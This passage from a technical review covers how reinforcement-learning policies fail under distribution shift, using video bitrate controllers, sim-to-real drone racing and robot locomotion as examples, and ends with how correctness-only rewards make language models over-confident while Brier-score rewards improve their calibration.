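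The transition dynamics differ between the simulator and the internet even if the recorded speeds are representative. The simulator replays the recorded speed whatever the policy does, while on a real connection the speed also depends on the size of the chunk and on other traffic. Fugu's results support this explanation. The version in the table, which learned from Puffer's own records to forecast download times, beat the buffer rule on both measures. A version trained in the emulator performed far worse on the live site than any other program.

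Fugu also benefits from representing uncertainty in its forecasts. Its network gives a probability for each possible download time, so the planner can account for a small chance of a long delay. When Yan and colleagues restricted the network to its single most likely forecast, the share of time spent stalled was five times as high, though this test covered only 39 days of viewing.

Versions of Fugu trained up to 11 months earlier did about as well as one retrained every day. This suggests that Puffer's connections changed little in ways that affected Fugu, so Pensieve's problem probably came more from the difference between its training conditions and those on Puffer than from gradual change on the site.

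The Puffer results do not show whether Pensieve was over-confident, because Yan and colleagues compared stalls and picture quality and did not publish Pensieve's action probabilities or value estimates.

### Learned policies that kept their lead

A similar policy did slightly better than the existing hand-written one at Facebook. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a week-long test on more than 30 million viewing sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, and stalls fell by 0.4%, a change that Yan and colleagues consider within statistical noise. On connections slower than half a megabit per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%.

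Two features of the Facebook test reduced the risk of a harmful shift. First, the policy trained on more than 100,000 traces from the same video platform. Second, Facebook ran a formula in place of the neural network. Mao and colleagues made this replacement after noticing that the network's choices followed a nearly linear pattern. The formula has three adjustable numbers and uses only the predicted speed and the buffer level. In simulation, video stalled 0.8% more with the formula than with the network, but engineers could read the formula and check how it would behave. A linear policy trained directly by reinforcement learning did not beat the existing program, so the network was useful for finding the formula.

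Later, a learned policy clearly won on Puffer too. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary training gives a policy too little practice on slow connections. In two months of Puffer traces, fewer than 6.5% had an average speed below the average bitrate of the highest-quality video. On the rest, a policy can often choose the best version with little risk, so most of its practice teaches it little about avoiding stalls. Plume groups traces with similar features and trains the policy more on the groups it can learn most from.

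Their policy, Gelato, ran on Puffer for more than a year and was the first program there to improve significantly on both picture quality and stalls. It stalled 78% less than Fugu. Reinforcement learning therefore did not make Pensieve's result unavoidable. Gelato has a new design as well as better training, so the comparison with Fugu does not isolate the effect of the sampling.

### Thirty mismatched pairs

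Rotman and colleagues tested Pensieve under larger and more controlled shifts. They trained a separate policy on each of six sets of connection speeds. Two sets came from real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were synthetic, with each speed drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. They then tested each policy on the other five sets, which gave 30 mismatched pairs of training and test sets.

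Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six cases where the training and test speeds came from the same set, but usually lost in the 30 mismatched pairs. The policies trained on the Belgian network and on one of the synthetic sets lost nine of their ten mismatched tests. In some mismatched pairs, Pensieve did worse than a program that picks every bitrate at random.

To compare networks of different difficulty, Rotman and colleagues set random choice to 0 and the buffer rule to 1:

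normalised score = (Q − Q_random) / (Q_buffer − Q_random)

Q is the policy's QoE on the test set. If random choice scores 20 and the buffer rule scores 120, a policy with a QoE of 70 has a normalised score of 0.5, and one with −80 has −1. When the buffer rule barely beats random choice, the denominator is small, so a modest loss becomes a huge negative score. A few such pairs can dominate an average, so the median is also worth checking.

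These shifts were probably harsher than most that a deployed player would meet. In the synthetic sets each speed is independent of the one before, whereas a real connection that is slow now will often be slow a few seconds later. The synthetic sets also overlap. A gamma distribution with shape 1 is an exponential distribution, so two of the four sets differ only in that one is twice as fast on average. The 30 pairs are good evidence that Pensieve can fail very badly on an unfamiliar network, but they are not a random sample of the networks it would meet in practice.

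### Three alarms and a switch

Rotman and colleagues then added an alarm to Pensieve that switches control to the buffer rule, the fallback policy. They compared three signals that might show when Pensieve is unreliable.

The state alarm checks whether recent speeds resemble those in training. After each download, it calculates the average and standard deviation of the last ten speeds. Several of the latest pairs form a sample, which is given to a one-class support vector machine, a program that has learned a boundary around most of the training data. If the sample falls outside the boundary three times in a row, the buffer rule takes over. The alarm used the 5 latest pairs for the real networks and 30 for the synthetic ones, whose speeds varied more. Because the pairs overlap, a sample covers the last 14 downloads on the real networks (about one minute of video in 4-second chunks) and the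 last 39 on the synthetic ones (more than two and a half minutes). A longer record gives steadier evidence but can increase the detection delay.

The policy alarm uses an ensemble of five Pensieve policies that differ only in their random starting weights. It measures how far each policy's action probabilities are from the group's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(πᵢ ∥ π̄) = Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a) / π̄(a))

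Here πᵢ(a) is policy i's probability for bitrate a, and π̄(a) is the average across policies. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The value alarm keeps a single policy and trains five networks to estimate its value. It adds up the distances of their estimates from the average. Both ensemble alarms first discard the two members furthest from the average. For example, if the value estimates are 10, 40, 42, 44 and 60, the alarm drops 10 and 60. The remaining three average 42, and their distances from it add up to 4. Discarding two members prevents one badly trained network from triggering the alarm, but it also removes estimates that might have differed for a valid reason.

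The ensemble alarms calculate how much disagreement has varied over the last five steps, and switch to the buffer rule when this variance stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. A sudden rise in disagreement can therefore trigger the alarm, but disagreement that was high and perfectly constant from the start would not, because its variance would be zero.

An alarm that goes off constantly would appear to work very well on unfamiliar networks just by always using the buffer rule, so the thresholds had to be set carefully. Rotman and colleagues first fixed the settings of the state alarm, then adjusted the two ensemble alarms until all three versions of Pensieve had the same QoE on familiar networks. Any difference on unfamiliar networks then came from the quality of the signal rather than from a greater tendency to switch.

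### Why disagreement among policies did worst

All three alarms improved Pensieve's minimum, average and median scores across the 30 mismatched pairs. The state alarm had the best minimum and average. The value alarm had the best maximum, and its median was about the same as the state alarm's. The policy alarm helped in many pairs but failed very badly in a few, so its median was slightly better than those of the other two alarms, but its minimum was much lower and its average was below that of random choice.

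Rotman and colleagues suggest that the policy alarm did worst because different policies can be good at the same task. One policy might build a large buffer before raising the bitrate, while another raises it early and lowers it as soon as problems appear. Both could earn a high return on familiar networks and still disagree at many steps. The alarm's threshold had to be high to avoid constant false alarms on those networks, and the alarm then missed real shifts.

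The value networks all predict the return of the same policy, so each state has only one correct answer, and their disagreement should be small in familiar network conditions. The threshold can then be lower, and a rise in disagreement is easier to detect. Rotman and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and did not test it separately. It is still a useful warning about ensembles of policies, because their disagreement reflects both missing knowledge and harmless differences in how the policies choose actions.

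The state alarm was safer because it switched whenever speeds looked unfamiliar, whether or not Pensieve was performing well. The value alarm could leave Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar network if the value networks gave similar estimates, which allowed both a higher best score and a lower worst score. It also took much longer to train. Training took less than 8 seconds for the state alarm, about 4 hours for each value network and about 8 hours for each policy. All three took at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible when decisions are seconds apart.

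Rotman and colleagues measured QoE but did not compare Pensieve's value estimates with its actual returns. The results for the 30 pairs therefore show severe performance losses, but not how over-confident Pensieve was when it failed.

### What the alarms cost when nothing had changed

On familiar networks, all three protected versions did better than the buffer rule but worse than Pensieve alone. Even when the test data come from the same source as the training data, some stretches look unusual by chance. Each false alarm then replaces Pensieve with the buffer rule, which performs worse on these networks.

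Whether the alarm is worth this loss in quality depends mainly on how common shifts are. Suppose Pensieve averages a QoE of 1.2 per chunk on familiar networks and the buffer rule averages 1.0. If false alarms give the buffer rule a fifth of the chunks, the average falls to 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.16, a loss of 0.04. On unfamiliar networks, suppose Pensieve averages 0 and the version with the alarm averages 0.8. If a share p of sessions involve an unfamiliar network, the alarm raises the overall average when 0.8p is greater than 0.04(1 − p), which means p must exceed about 5%. An operator who cares more about the worst sessions than about the average might use the alarm even if p is much lower.

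The experiment used one learned policy, one video and one fallback, and Rotman and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They also left open how other ways of setting thresholds would change the comparison.

### Unfamiliar networks that do no harm

A state alarm is useful only if the features it checks are related to failure. He and Liu tested this relation in 2026 by training Pensieve and a newer learned policy, Merina, on one set of traces. They then shuffled the speeds within those traces, which left the average and variance unchanged. On the shuffled traces, both policies lost their lead over RobustMPC, the cautious planning program. But both kept their full lead on broadband traces with a different average and variance.

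An alarm based on a network's overall average and variance would therefore have been wrong both times. Rotman and colleagues' state alarm uses short windows, which could help it detect the shuffling. For example, the speeds 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in any order. But the standard deviation of the first five rises from 0 to almost 2 if shuffling turns them into 1, 5, 1, 5, 1. The state alarm might still go off for the harmless broadband traces.

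He and Liu's own remedy is to include a hand-written rule's choice in the policy network's internal features from the start of training. Their policy, trained on 3G traces alone, outperformed the other learned policies and the rules on eight unfamiliar datasets. This approach works without an alarm, but an operator can't use it to detect when the policy has become unreliable.

### A fallback can fail too

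Tests on unfamiliar networks have become more systematic. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced two benchmarks with dedicated out-of-distribution test sets, because most learned bitrate policies are trained on a limited range of traces. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) compared learned policies and hand-written rules on nine real datasets, five of which supplied the policies' training traces. FDASH, in the table below, is another hand-written rule.

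| Test networks | Pensieve | Buffer rule | RobustMPC | FDASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets used in training | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 4G | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.77 | −3.82 |
| 5G | 1.18 | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.03 |
| Wi-Fi | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.16 | −13.48 |
| Norwegian 3G | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −4.98 |

Pensieve did far worse than the buffer rule on 5G, but it was clearly better on Wi-Fi and about equal on 4G. An alarm that switched to the buffer rule on every unfamiliar network would have helped greatly on 5G and done harm on Wi-Fi. The choice of fallback matters just as much, because a hand-written rule can also fail. FDASH was the best of the four on 5G but disastrous on Wi-Fi.

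ReForge chooses among five existing policies and rules, which it leaves unchanged, using a short list of if–then conditions based on recent network speeds and the buffer level. For each new network, the system records 16 episodes and a language model rewrites the list. The new list is used only if simulations show a better average across all networks so far, with no network falling more than 0.01 below its previous best. After four new networks, the average QoE over the nine datasets had risen from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for RobustMPC alone. ReForge measures which policy or rule works best rather than inferring it from how unfamiliar the network is, but it can't protect the first viewers on a new network because it needs recordings of their sessions.

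A lower score after a shift may also just mean that the new network is harder. *NetRL* (2026) trained a bitrate policy on broadband traces and tested it on two sets of harder synthetic traces. Every method in the comparison scored lower, including BOLA, a hand-written rule, which fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on one set and 0.56 on the other. The learned policy still scored highest on both, with 0.53 and 0.68, so switching to BOLA would have lowered the score further.

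*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses regret to separate hard conditions from avoidable mistakes. Its system, REGUARD, searches for realistic network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written rules. If a connection is so poor that every program fails, the regret is small and REGUARD keeps searching. It found conditions in which Pensieve and two other learned network controllers lost between 43% and 64% of the performance they could have had. One of Pensieve's mistakes was choosing bitrates too high for a connection that was slowing down.

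The system then compares the controller's choices with those of the rule that succeeded and turns the differences into short corrections, such as choosing a lower bitrate, that each apply only in a certain kind of state. The corrections closed 79–85% of the worst gaps in the first round and left performance under normal conditions the same or slightly better. When conditions haven't changed, they therefore sacrifice less performance than a full switch to the buffer rule. Like the attacks on KataGo, the search shows how badly a controller can fail but not how often viewers would experience such failures. The corrections also helped in difficult conditions generated by other tools, but they can't be expected to cover a failure unlike any the search has found.

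*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies the value alarm outside video, to a learned controller for an electricity network. In any state where the uncertainty of the controller's value estimate reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest action that satisfies the modelled limits on the equipment. The optimiser considers only the current period, so a false alarm could replace a controller that can plan ahead with one that can't.

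## Robots trained in simulation and used in the physical world

Pensieve learned in a simulator that left out how a real connection responds to the size of a download. Robot simulators leave out far more, and a robot that acts on a wrong prediction can break itself or something else. Engineers still use these simulators because an untrained policy's mistakes do no damage in simulation, and a simulator can run a hundred copies of the robot at once.

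### Where a simulator and a machine differ

Contact between surfaces is hard to simulate. Whether a foot grips or slides depends on fine details of both surfaces, which a simulator usually reduces to a few numbers, such as a coefficient of friction. Delay also matters, because a policy trained with motors that respond instantly will correct too late or too strongly when real motors need time to respond. Machines change with use. As a battery drains, the same command turns a propeller more slowly, and a knock can tilt a camera by a degree or two. Sensors blur, drift and reach their limits. Drag and turbulence are difficult to predict at high speed. In the five-part scheme, faulty sensing changes the observation mechanism, and most of the other problems change the transition dynamics.

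Drone racing involves nearly all of these. Small aircraft with four propellers fly through a series of square gates at up to about 100 km/h. Human pilots steer using video from a camera on the drone.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced at the level of human champions. Its perception system uses camera images, motion sensors and a map of the track to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. A small policy network turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. Only the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, using PPO in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. It received rewards for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly. A crash brought a penalty and ended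 the episode.

Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected the simulator. An early policy flew the real drone for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system measured its true position. The researchers compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates and the simulator's predictions. The errors in the drone's estimates looked random, so they fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible patterns of error. The errors in the simulated physics were largely repeatable, so they predicted each one from the five most similar recorded moments. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of corrections changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

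Kaufmann and colleagues also tested Swift in simulation, where they could change the physics and the sensor noise separately. They compared it with a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained on randomised conditions and a conventional planner. All three alternatives completed the track under ideal conditions, but none completed a lap once either the physics or the observations became realistic. Swift succeeded in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Swift, because it had learned from real flight data. When they gave the other methods the same model of sensor noise, all three got further, but only Swift finished reliably.

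Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The policy had trained alone and received no information about the other drone, so it flew equally hard whether it was far ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

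Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift's perception system relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. They add that Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies.

A lighting failure would begin in the gate detector, a network that finds gates in images and was not trained by reinforcement learning. The policy would then receive a wrong position. Its observation consists of 31 numbers describing the drone's state, the next gate and the previous command, and none of them indicates how reliable the position estimate is. The policy therefore can't learn to slow down just because that estimate has become unreliable. The value network would not help during a race either, because it is not deployed on the drone. Kaufmann and colleagues report lap times,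 crashes and distances from the gates, but no measure of the policy's confidence.

### Racing without motion capture, 2025 and 2026

Swift raced in a room where its team could measure the drone's errors precisely. Teams at an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi could not do this, because the organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera plus motion sensors, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports the paper's publication in *Science Robotics* that October and contrasts the competition with Swift's controlled laboratory setting.

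The winning drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human in the knockout. But the drone wasn't dependable. The official results list no finishing time for it in the final, and none for any of its three human opponents in their races against it.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies and named each after its best time in seconds. M23, the most reliable, completed 88.4% of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development or hardware problems. M17, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, completed five of seven. Flying faster almost certainly reduced reliability, but these results can't show by how much, because the policies also differed in their rewards and training conditions.

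Simulation predicted the policies' lap times well but their crashes poorly. Each policy succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, even when the drone's physical parameters were varied by up to 30%. The simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some real crashes.

M17 crashed twice because thrust and vibration in tight turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, making its readings badly wrong. The filter that estimates the drone's position relied on those readings, so its estimates quickly became inaccurate. The team added a check that compares measured acceleration with the acceleration expected from a model of the drone. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the filter uses the model's value, increases its uncertainty estimate and relies more on the camera. M17 completed two of four flights without the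 check and all three with it. Three flights are too few to prove much, since a drone with a 50% chance of success would also complete three in a row one time in eight. But when the team replayed the logs of the failed flights, the corrected filter accurately tracked the drone's path into the gate.

This combines a detector and a fallback in a single component, and is the closest these racing studies come to showing over-confidence. The filter had placed too much confidence in a position estimate based on saturated readings, and part of the repair was to lower that confidence. However, engineers designed the filter by hand. The reward-trained policy still treats every estimate as exact, which Bahnam and colleagues list as a limitation.

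The system could also tolerate some other faults. Electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images over ten flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but crashed on one flight when the camera failed completely and on another when 75% of the images were corrupted. In the 75% case, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed one gate before hitting the next. The flexible camera mount also shifted after impacts and repairs, so the team would fly a lap with one of the safer policies, compare where the gates appeared with where they should have appeared, and correct the camera angles.

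The drone could not detect other drones, and in a four-drone race it caught up with a slower one and flew into it. Swift had lost races in the same way. A plausible reason in both cases is that the drone was trained alone. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) trained drones by racing them against each other and rewarding them for winning instead of for progress along the track. These policies learned to overtake and block, and they transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with the same simulator and hardware. They also worked to some degree against opponents that were not in their training.

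Minchan Kim, a human pilot, won the next Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026, beating a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). With the score at four wins each, the autonomous drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and did not recover, according to DroneDJ (2026). The autonomous drones were still extremely fast. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* gives best laps of 12.032 seconds for TII Racing and 12.832 seconds for MAVLAB, the 2025 winner. One race is weak evidence of who is better overall, but this one ended with the weakness that Kaufmann and colleagues had described in 2023. *On Your Own* (2025), on racing in halls without tracking equipment, still lists estimating position at extreme speed and transferring from simulation to reality among the open problems.

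### Domain randomisation and its price

Swift's designers made one simulator more accurate. Domain randomisation instead trains a policy in many inaccurate simulators, in the hope that the real machine falls somewhere among them. Let ξ stand for a set of physical parameters, such as motor strength and drag. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws ξ from a distribution p(ξ) that the engineers have chosen. Training looks for the policy that maximises

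J(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J_ξ(π) is the expected return of policy π under parameters ξ. This has the same form as the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, except that the engineers choose the distribution instead of deriving it from the agent's experience.

Using one policy for every ξ can reduce performance on some robots. Suppose a drone is equally likely to have weak, normal or strong motors, which let it take a certain turn at up to 8, 10 or 12 metres per second respectively. The reward is the speed if the drone makes the turn and −10 if it crashes. Flying at 8 always earns 8. Flying at 10 earns (−10 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 3.3, on average, and flying at 12 earns about −2.7. The best single speed is therefore 8, even though a drone with normal motors could safely fly at 10.

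Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this trade-off on real drones. They estimated the parameters of two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, and trained policies with each parameter varied by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each policy then made three 12-second flights. These are the averages for the 5-inch drone:

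| Variation in training | Return in simulation | Return in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 72.2 | 46.3 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 71.3 | 48.3 |
| 30% | 74.1 | 62.9 | 41.7 |
| General policy | 77.5 | 61.1 | 46.0 |

The policy with the best simulated return performed by far the worst in real flight. Training with a little variation fixed most of the problem, and adding more mainly made the drone slower. The 3-inch drone showed the same pattern, and 10% variation again gave the highest real return. The third flight of each set used a nearly empty battery, which made little difference to the policies trained with variation.

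In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed almost every time on the other, even with 30% variation, because the two sets of parameters did not overlap. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights with the smaller drone and 1.2% with the larger. Randomisation therefore doesn't generally protect against unfamiliar machines, and it depends on engineers guessing the right parameters and ranges. Policies don't always fail outside those ranges, though. The Abu Dhabi winner stayed in control during its fastest lap even though some measured forces went beyond the 30% variation used to test it.

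Ferede and colleagues flew with motion capture, so their results concern errors in the physics and hardly test errors in sensing. Engineers can also randomise images. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and appearance of the gates, and the resulting network flew a real drone without further training. The network learned from a collected set of images rather than from reward, so its success is evidence about randomisation but not about reinforcement learning.

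### Inferring the conditions from recent motion

In the example with three kinds of motor, a policy that knew which motors it had could fly at 8, 10 or 12 to match them, and average 10 instead of 8. Online adaptation is meant to recover this loss by inferring the hidden parameters during use. For example, if a robot moves less than expected for the push it commanded, its motors may be weak or its load heavy.

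The best-known example is the four-legged robot in *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which was trained in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a walking policy learns from rewards while receiving a short code computed from the true friction, load, motor strength and other hidden conditions. In the second, another network learns to predict that code from about half a second of the robot's recent states and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the correct code. On the real robot, the true conditions are unknown, so the policy uses the predicted code instead.

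In the team's trials, the robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials down steps on a hiking trail, although its training had included no stairs and no ground that sinks or shifts. The second network produces a code on any surface, familiar or not, without indicating whether the code is reliable. The code helps the policy adjust, but it doesn't warn that conditions are unfamiliar, and it comes with no guaranteed error rate.

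Adaptation doesn't always improve performance. Ferede and colleagues gave their racing policy its last few actions or states as extra input, which might have let it infer the drone's parameters, but found no clear improvement. Supplying the true parameters did not clearly help either, so poor inference can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest longer training, different settings or another way of representing the parameters. Adapting may also help little in a fast race if one cautious style suits most drones, although their experiment did not test this.

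### Robust-Gymnasium

Races and outdoor walks are realistic but hard to repeat exactly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 60 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, in which researchers can separately disturb the state or reward the agent observes, the action it carries out, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change to the robot's body or an outside influence such as wind, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally.

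"Post-training" tests involve a distributional shift because the disturbance appears only after the agent has learned. In "in-training" tests, the agent also learns under the disturbance, so a low score may just mean that the task is harder. Gu and colleagues used in-training tests for most of their comparisons.

| Algorithm and task | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, running robot | Noise on observations or actions | Return falls quickly as noise grows, most of all when noise begins after training |
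| OMPO, four-legged and hopping robots | Changing gravity and wind, or changing body shape | Large fall |
| RSC, ATLA and DBC, robot arm | Linked changes to objects, such as position and color | RSC holds up best |
| CRPO and PCRPO, walking robot with safety limits | Noise on actions or on the observed safety cost | CRPO degrades quickly, PCRPO holds up better |
| MAPPO and IPPO, robot controlled by several agents | Noise on observations, actions or rewards | Both degrade, though for MAPPO less when only some agents are affected |

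OMPO, RSC, ATLA and DBC are all designed for robustness, so that label alone guarantees little. PCRPO did better with some disturbances than without them, which fits the case for varied training, but its reward fell when the noise affected its observations. In another test, false observations chosen by a language model reduced a PPO agent's return more than random noise did.

Gu and colleagues plot these declines as curves over training and give no table of returns, so readers can rank algorithms within each task more reliably than they can say how much return an algorithm such as PPO loses. Most comparisons rest on three to five training runs. Some disturbances are also extreme. In the four-legged robot's task, gravity varies between its normal strength and twice that, which won't happen on Earth, though a heavy load could have a partly similar effect. The benchmark records reward and, in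 the safety tasks, cost, but not the policies' confidence.

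## Language models facing new questions and renamed tools

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence more easily than a robot's, because they can ask the model for an answer and the percentage chance that it is correct, then compare those percentages with how often the answers are right.

A language model is a policy that acts on text. Its state is the text so far, including the user's question, any list of tools and whatever the model has already written. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Adding the chosen token to the text gives the next state. In the most common reasoning training, a program compares the finished answer with a known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A question on an unfamiliar subject is a change in the initial state, p(s). Renaming a tool is closer to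 a change in the observation mechanism, since the tool works as before and only its written label differs.

### Why a guess costs no more than an abstention

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the date of an obscure battle correctly. Guessing scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A wrong date also scores 0, so there is no penalty for guessing, and marking the date as a guess doesn't raise the score.

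The same holds in GRPO, the training algorithm used in most of the experiments below. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question and gives each response an advantage, (r − m)/σ, where r is its reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If two of eight responses are correct, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether it admits ignorance or makes a confident error.

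In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this reward drives models towards extreme confidence. The average reward on a question equals the total probability the model gives to correct responses. They conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on a single response. That conclusion is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, but the reward doesn't prevent the model from concentrating on one. When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

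### Calibration and calibration error

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 80 questions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 52 right, which is 65%. It answers another 20 with an average confidence of 55% and gets 11 right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24.

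Because of the absolute value, ECE counts under-confidence as well as over-confidence. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking.

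### Qwen2.5-7B on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had good reason to doubt many of its answers. They rewarded one copy of the model only for correctness. Another copy also stated its confidence and lost reward when that confidence was wrong. They then tested the two copies on HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics.

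| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained on correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-trained model's calibration errors equal its error rates (1 − 0.630 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46). A model that stated 100% confidence every time would score the same way, because all its answers would fall in one bin with a confidence of 1. Other results in the paper confirm this reading. Almost all the model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 0.9 and 1, its AUROC of 0.50 is what a constant confidence would give, and its calibration error is within 0.01 of its error rate on each of the six other sets.

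Correctness training therefore did not improve the model's confidence estimates on HotpotQA, even though ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, since average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE. Training raised confidence to nearly 100%, but ECE still fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE. The measured over-confidence on those tasks came without a loss of performance, since the trained model was still slightly more accurate than the base model.

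However, the correctness-trained model had never practised stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues obtained one by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the model's answer and letting the model complete it. They also tried using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, which needs no such prompt, and the ECE was about as bad (0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.42 elsewhere). On HotpotQA, nearly all of these probabilities were too high, but they still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72).

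When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both trained models gave a wrong name, but the correctness-trained model stated 100% confidence and the calibration-trained model stated 25%.

Calibration training worked less well outside HotpotQA, and the average ECE of 0.21 combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the calibration-trained model got 12.1% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it was still seriously over-confident. On CommonsenseQA it got 91.3% right with an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly under-confidence, because a model that is wrong 9% of the time can't be over-confident by much more than 9 points overall. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was nearly certain of its answers and the test was easy.

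Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced ECE only a little, from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward. A second open model, OLMo-2-7B, gave similar results. With Qwen3-8B, the benefit on HotpotQA was smaller (0.36 to 0.23), and correctness training had barely changed that model's calibration.

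### How a Brier penalty rewards honesty

The calibration-trained model received the reward

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

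In the last form, the term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so stating any other confidence lowers the expected reward. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. With p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The correctness reward would average 0.6 in both cases.

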